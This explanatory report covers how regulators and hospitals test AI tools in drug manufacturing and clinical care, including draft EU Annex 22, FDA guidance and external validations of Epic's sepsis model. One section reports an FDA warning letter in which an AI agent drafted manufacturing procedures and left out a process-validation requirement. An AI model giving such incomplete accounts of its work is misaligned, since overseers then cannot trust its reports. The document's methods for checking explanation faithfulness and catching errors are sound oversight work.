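A separate section of the draft covers confidence. During testing, the system should log the model's confidence in each classification, where applicable. The company should set a threshold so that the model classifies only when suitable. If its confidence is very low, the company should consider having it return "undecided".

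Suppose a model inspects 10,000 vials and gets 20 wrong. The company sends the 300 vials with the lowest confidence to a human inspector. If 15 of the 20 mistakes are among them and the inspector corrects them all, only 5 mistakes remain. If only 2 are among them because the model was highly confident about most of its mistakes, 18 remain after the same amount of work. The company can measure in advance how many mistakes fall in the low-confidence group by comparing the logged confidence with the test results.

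For vial inspection, a good confidence score may be more useful than a heat map because it shows the inspector which vials to recheck. It doesn't identify the defect, but she can usually find it herself by examining the vial.

Drapeau argues that this control is poorly suited to language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, which does not measure whether the sentence is true. It could assign a very high probability to the words "no deviation" in a batch report because most batch reports contain them, even if this batch had a deviation.

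### Why the model has to give the same answer twice

The draft allows only static, deterministic models in critical applications. A static model does not keep learning from new data, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Language models and other generative AI may answer the same question differently each time, so under the draft companies should not use them in critical applications. Companies could use them for other work if a qualified person is responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

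A model can meet the draft's conditions without being explainable or accurate. A large image network will meet them if its developers freeze it, though it may be as hard to understand as a language model. A deterministic model may also miss a certain kind of crack, and it will then miss that kind every time.

They do let an investigator repeat a decision. If a patient finds glass in a vial three years after the factory released it, the investigator can run the stored photograph through the same version of the model and confirm that it accepted the vial. She can then brighten the photograph or crop out the label to learn what the model was responding to. This requires the factory to have kept both the photograph and the model. Under the draft, companies would have to keep their test data and control changes to the model, but it does not expressly require them to keep every photograph from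 production.

With a language model, she might get a different answer on the second try, and she could not tell whether the first was due to chance. The model might also have changed. Drapeau notes that a company using a supplier's model over the internet may not control, or even notice, changes to it. The draft's rules on independent testing would also require the company to prove that its test cases were absent from the model's training data, which it can't do.

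Developers can reduce the first of these problems by setting a language model to always choose the most probable next word, as Xu and colleagues did with their medical questions. This makes the model more repeatable but not more truthful. A rule based on repeatability alone might therefore admit some language models that are no more trustworthy than before and exclude a variable model whose errors a company could measure and control.

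Industry groups made related objections when the European Commission consulted on the draft. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), in its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, asked for the annex to state clearly that the industry's usual methods of managing quality risks apply to AI. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to the EMA's meeting notes.

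The comments led the EMA to reconsider the exclusion of generative AI. Brendan Cuddy of the EMA told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would have to decide whether the text could focus on a model's effect on the product rather than on whether the model is deterministic. The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*, 2026), where it asked experts how reliably safeguards can detect invented data, what evidence would show that the safeguards work, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human oversight. The first topic on the draft agenda was how regulators might permit models that adapt or vary (EMA, *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop*, 2026).

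None of this has changed the published text so far. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (4 November 2026) reports that the annex was still a draft. The EMA expected a final version by the end of 2026, and according to Drapeau, the inspectors plan to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of the year.

### When each answer looks reasonable

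The draft also lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company must then define that person's responsibility, monitor her training and the consistency of her work, and keep records of her reviews. Depending on the risk, she may have to check every output.

In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes how such a review failed at one of his clients, a drug company that had built a tool to classify deviations, which are departures from the approved way of making a product. The tool read a description of each incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk level. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable.

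A few months later, the company compared the results by site and found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, although some should have been rated high. Its developers had trained it on data from a factory that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. The tool gave deviations a lower score when words such as "sterile" were missing.

This is one consultant's account, without figures, but the mechanism is plausible. An explanation from the tool might not have helped the team, because a statement that an incident involved no risk to sterility could have been true, and the reviewer would probably have accepted it. A count by site revealed the problem without explaining any classification. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

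The same kind of count would help in drug safety. A tool that never read scanned letters could produce Naranjo tables that each look complete, but it would find other possible causes much less often in reports with scanned attachments than in typed ones.

### A rule the agent did not mention

In an April 2026 warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA objected to a manufacturer's use of AI agents. The company made homeopathic drugs in Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. It told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product.

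The FDA said the company broke the rules by not reviewing these documents for accuracy and compliance. The letter lists no errors in the documents, so the violation did not depend on the AI having written anything false.

The letter also gives an example of "overreliance". The company had sold its drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means showing that the process reliably produces what it should. When the inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never told her.

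A faithful explanation of each document could have shown why the agent included a step in a procedure, but the owner needed to know that the agent had left out a requirement. Only someone who already knew what should be there could have noticed the omission, as with the missing medication search in the apixaban case. If the company resumes production, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear everything an AI agent produces for this work.

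The case is weak evidence of how well-run companies use agents, because the inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had not tested its finished products for harmful microbes. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes the letter as the first to cite a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

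### Evidence about new drugs

Companies also use AI to produce evidence that a new drug is safe, effective or well made. The FDA proposed a way to assess such evidence in draft guidance of January 2025. It uses the term "credibility" for the trust that evidence can justify in a model's output for one particular use. The company works through seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
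2. Define the model's exact role, or "context of use".
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the use.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug being tested can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts which trial participants are at low risk, and those people go home after a dose while the others stay in hospital for monitoring. Using the model is high-risk because only its prediction determines who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone. In another example, a model checks how full each vial is. The factory also measures a sample from every batch, so the decision depends less on the model and the standard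 of evidence for the model can be lower.

The guidance acknowledges that it can be difficult to understand how an AI model reaches its conclusions. In response, it asks the company for details of how the company developed and tested the model, but does not generally require an explanation of each prediction. For the trial participants, the crucial evidence would be how many similar patients the model had wrongly classified as low risk in testing. A list of the features behind one person's score might help a doctor notice an outdated blood test, but it could not provide that number.

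In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA jointly published principles of good AI practice in drug development, which the EMA says apply to medicines for people and animals. The principles include a clearly defined use, well-documented data and testing in proportion to the risk. They mention explainability as something for developers to consider and communicate to users, but don't specify how much is enough.

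A company could therefore face different explanation requirements for two opaque models. For a model that predicts which trial participants can safely go home, the company could rely mainly on test results to justify its use to the FDA. For a model that checks vials for cracks at a European factory, the draft annex would also require the company to record and review the features behind the model's decisions, although a missed crack may be less dangerous than a participant sent home by mistake.

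## How can a hospital test whether a tool deserves trust?

A hospital can learn whether a tool works without understanding how it works. It can compare the tool's outputs with what happened to its own patients, run a trial, and keep counting mistakes once the tool is in use. Often nobody has done this work, although writers who want validation to replace explanation assume that it gets done. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of 75 studies of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, found that only 27 of the studies reported a test on outside patients and only 3 had prospective evidence.

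### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

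The model raised alerts in 6,971 of these stays (18%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and flagged the other 843, so about 12% of its alerts were correct. Most of the correct alerts gave doctors no new information. Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well under that definition without helping with the cases doctors miss. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. A hospital that saw only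 the AUC could not have known that the definitions differed.

According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false positives. The threshold doesn't explain the AUC, which takes every threshold into account, and a higher one would have missed even more patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) points out that the hospital's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

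Kamran and colleagues also tested whether the model was detecting sepsis or detecting that doctors already suspected it. They recalculated the AUC for 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time leaving out scores that came after a certain point:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those that also came before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
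| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than chance at telling who would develop sepsis, much like the invented tool that relied on blood-culture orders. Some of the drop in performance may be because earlier scores are based on fewer measurements. Either way, the model is of little use to a hospital that wants early warnings. The researchers found the drop by using the times of scores and orders in the hospital's records, without an explanation of any score.

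An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model helped patients. That is possible, because an alert might prompt staff to act sooner when they already suspect sepsis.

### What has happened to the model since

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found an average AUC of 0.65 for the first version of Epic's sepsis model. In one study of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Epic's figures are not always too high. Its model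 for predicting general deterioration had an average AUC of 0.79 in the same review by Patel and colleagues, almost exactly what Epic had reported.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared them at the same four health systems, where the first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and the second 0.82 to 0.92. The second version still had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 on predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so it seems to depend much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

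Hospitals still have to test the new version locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's threshold.

### How to count the alerts

The cleanest local test is to run the tool silently, scoring patients without showing staff the scores. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version this way, without tuning it to their own patients. Using one score per hospital stay, they measured an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

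The figures differ because the first method ignores many false alerts. Suppose a patient triggers alerts on Monday and Tuesday and develops sepsis on Thursday, an hour after a third alert. The first method counts one correct alert. But the nurse had to respond to three, and the ones on Monday and Tuesday came too early to be useful.

Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after one fires, and the four-system study recommends this. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alert can silence the tool just before the patient deteriorates. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the tool with the muting applied.

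A silent test also has to be large. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, 1,000 stays will include only 40 cases. A measured catch rate of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 10,000 stays.

### Trials of tools in use

Finding out whether patients benefit takes a trial, because nobody acts on the scores in a silent test. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest trials of a language model in routine care. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care.

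Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the others, so a high failure rate there would have made the tool look worse than it was.

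Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations judged the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes better with the tool, but the researchers detected no improvement in prescribing or in the care of high blood pressure. An earlier study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), had found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results may all be right, since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, which left little room for improvement. But the tool may have improved the notes more than the care.

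A trial design from Nigeria could help to distinguish correct care plans from those that are only well written. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers drafted a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians compared the two plans without knowing which was which. They had examined the same patients, so they could recognise a well-written plan for the wrong disease. Laboratory tests also checked for common conditions.

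Better compliance with rules doesn't prove that patients do better. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial in which AI feedback raised compliance with a US standard for sepsis care from 70.1% to 82.9%, with no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could easily have missed an effect on deaths.

Some larger trials have found benefits. *Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes one by Huang and colleagues with 19,785 hospital patients. Their system recalculated standard clot-risk scores every six hours and texted doctors about high-risk patients. In hospital, 46% fewer patients developed clots, apparently an absolute reduction of 0.23 percentage points, or about one patient in 430. A trial of 15,965 patients, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), tested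 AI alerts based on heart tracings and met its primary outcome. Such results are good reasons to use a tool, but they don't show whether staff noticed when it was wrong.

A hospital group can also run a trial while introducing a tool. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, researchers at five Saudi hospitals first ran a simple sepsis alert silently, then made it visible on a few more of the 45 wards every two months, in random order. Every ward eventually got the alert, and the researchers could compare each ward before and after the change, as well as with wards that did not have the alert yet.

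### Monitoring after the launch

Accuracy is harder to measure once staff can see the alerts, because the alerts affect the outcome they predict. In the four-system study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Suppose the tool flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would have met the definition without the alerts. If the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 others whose organs are failing for a different reason, the tool will seem to have been right 30 times. If instead early treatment prevents organ failure in 5 of the original 20, the same tool will seem to have been right only 15 times.

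The researchers found no significant change in the overall sepsis rate after the new model went live, which is somewhat reassuring. They say the problem has no standard solution. One partial solution is for clinicians to review a random sample of records, including those of patients the tool did not flag, without seeing its output.

For each site, a hospital should also track how many patients the tool flags, which data are missing and how often staff override the tool. When the vendor changes the model, the hospital can rerun a fixed set of test cases and look for differences in the results.

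In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts. It judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 195, and the panel thought their decision on whether to follow the advice was justified in just 284 cases. The main problem was probably that clinicians ignored good advice, which testing the tool's accuracy alone would not have revealed.

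### When the tool should give no answer

Doctors need a tool's stated risks to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the outcome occurs. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, but a hospital can use the results of its silent test to convert the score into one. For example, it could tell doctors that 13 of every 100 local patients with similar scores developed sepsis. Calibration isn't enough, because a tool that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help doctors tell which patients are at higher risk.

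A method called conformal prediction can show when a tool's choice between diagnoses is uncertain. The hospital runs the tool on past cases with known answers and sets a cutoff that the correct diagnosis scores above in 90% of them. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis that scores above the cutoff. A list with one entry gives the doctor a clear suggestion, but if there are six, the tool should probably refer the case to a person.

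As long as new patients resemble the old ones, about 90% of the lists will include the correct diagnosis. But this is an average across all patients. If 90% of patients have common diseases and the tool's lists are right for 95% of them, the lists could be right for only 45% of the other 10%, who have rare diseases, and still reach 90% overall.

Withholding an answer also leaves some patients undetected. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because these scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that first hour without a blood count, so they never had a usable score. The study excluded them from its accuracy figures. If the tool catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases, and the hospital needs another way to find the rest. There is less evidence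 on how agents should handle uncertainty, which Fan and colleagues say researchers have evaluated less consistently.

### Planting errors to test the explanations

The tests above measure only the tool's performance. To test whether its explanations are useful, a hospital can plant known errors in realistic cases and see whether the explanations help reviewers find them. Waiting for natural errors would take too long. At the Kenyan rate of 42 bad alerts per 1,000, the hospital would have to review about 6,700 alerts to collect the roughly 280 errors that the test below requires.

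The test could work as follows:

1. Clinicians choose old cases and plant errors in the tool's copy of the record, for instance by removing the latest creatinine result. The tool then produces wrong advice along with its own explanation. If someone changed the advice by hand, it might no longer match the explanation, and the error would be too easy to spot.
2. They mix these with cases where the advice is right, perhaps 6 wrong cases in every 30. If too many are wrong, reviewers will become more suspicious than they are at work.
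3. A computer randomly assigns reviewers to see the advice with or without the explanation. Everyone gets the full patient record.
4. The hospital counts the errors caught and the correct recommendations overridden, and measures the time spent.

The planted errors should include some that the explanation doesn't reveal, such as a missed drug interaction. Otherwise, the test will make explanations look more useful than they are.

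Suppose reviewers catch 30% of errors without explanations, and the hospital wants to be able to detect an improvement to 50%. The number of wrong-advice cases needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.5 and p is their average, 0.4. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. The answer is about 93 cases per group.

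This assumes that every case has a different reviewer. Some reviewers tend to catch more errors than others, so several cases from one person provide less information than the same number from different people. To account for this, the hospital has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice cases per reviewer and ρ measures how similar one person's results are. With six such cases per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, so each group needs about 140 cases, or 24 reviewers.

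The hospital also has to measure how often reviewers reject correct advice. If the tool is wrong in 80 of every 1,000 real cases, raising the catch rate from 30% to 50% stops 16 more errors. But if explanations also lead reviewers to override 10% of correct recommendations instead of 5%, they will reject 46 more correct recommendations. Detecting that increase would take about 1,400 correct-advice cases per group at the same ρ, and 24 reviewers with 24 such cases each provide only 576. A hospital that can't recruit more reviewers should at least report how uncertain its override rate is.

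### Changing the fact that an explanation names

Explanations might help reviewers catch errors without being faithful, so faithfulness needs a separate test. In the apixaban case, the agent recommended the reduced dose and gave a creatinine of 1.6 as a reason. An engineer can change the result to 1.2 everywhere in a copy of the record, which makes 5 mg the correct dose, and then run the agent again.

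The edit has to change the correct answer, which most of the edits by Xu and colleagues did not. Their method of recording both the answer and whether the reasoning mentioned the edit gives four possible results here:

| | Dose changes to 5 mg | Dose stays at 2.5 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation gives 1.2 | The creatinine probably affected the dose | The agent reported the new result but didn't act on it |
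| Explanation still gives 1.6 | The explanation is wrong about the evidence | The agent probably missed the edit |

The engineer should run each version several times to allow for chance. She can also delete something the explanation doesn't mention, such as an old "keep on reduced dose" note, though this can reveal only causes she thinks to test.

If the agent responds correctly in all of 60 different cases, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below about 5%. (With no failures in n cases, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.)

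### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation. One common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into a few "features" from a list of thousands. Researchers look at which inputs activate a feature and give it a label, such as "pacemaker". They can then turn the feature up or down and see whether the output changes.

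*Insights into a Radiology-Specialised Multimodal Large Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kenza Bouzid and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. The researchers identified features for tubes, pacemakers, enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs, but had mixed success when they tried to control the reports by adjusting features.

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (2025), Hiba Ahsan and Byron Wallace found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to both "African American" and "incarceration". Strengthening this feature raised the estimated risk that a patient would become belligerent. A model's written reasoning would probably not reveal such a link. Adjusting the feature reduced bias in simple tasks but helped little in realistic clinical ones. In 2026, other researchers found that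 a single component was responsible for one network's attention to text in the corners of X-rays.

These methods don't yet help a clinician with an individual patient. Suppose a feature labelled "chest drain" is active while a model diagnoses a collapsed lung. The radiologist can already see the drain, and she still has to examine the lung. The model may have based the diagnosis on the drain or detected the drain without using it. An engineer would have to turn the feature off and run the model again to find out. Even then, the label is a guess based on examples, and the list of features doesn't capture all of the model's activity.

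As with heat maps, a developer has more use for the feature, because she can look for it across thousands of images.

### What needs the vendor's cooperation

A hospital can do some of this work alone. If it stores the tool's scores, it can compare them with outcomes and with when doctors placed orders, as Kamran and colleagues did. It can also count alerts and overrides at each site.

To plant errors or change a named fact, a hospital needs a copy of the tool that can run on edited records. To look inside the model, it needs the model's weights, which vendors of commercial products rarely release. It also can't find out on its own which patients the vendor trained the model on, read reasoning that the vendor hides, or keep using an old version after the vendor withdraws it. Even basic figures can be hard to obtain. The four-system study cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees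 as its source for Epic's own test results on the second version.

Singh called for more open-source models, which hospitals could easily test and turn off if they proved useless. A hospital that buys a commercial tool can ask for a test copy, exportable logs and advance notice of changes as conditions of the contract. If the vendor refuses the test copy, the hospital can still run the tool silently, collect its natural mistakes and show them to reviewers with and without explanations. But it could not reliably check whether those explanations are faithful.
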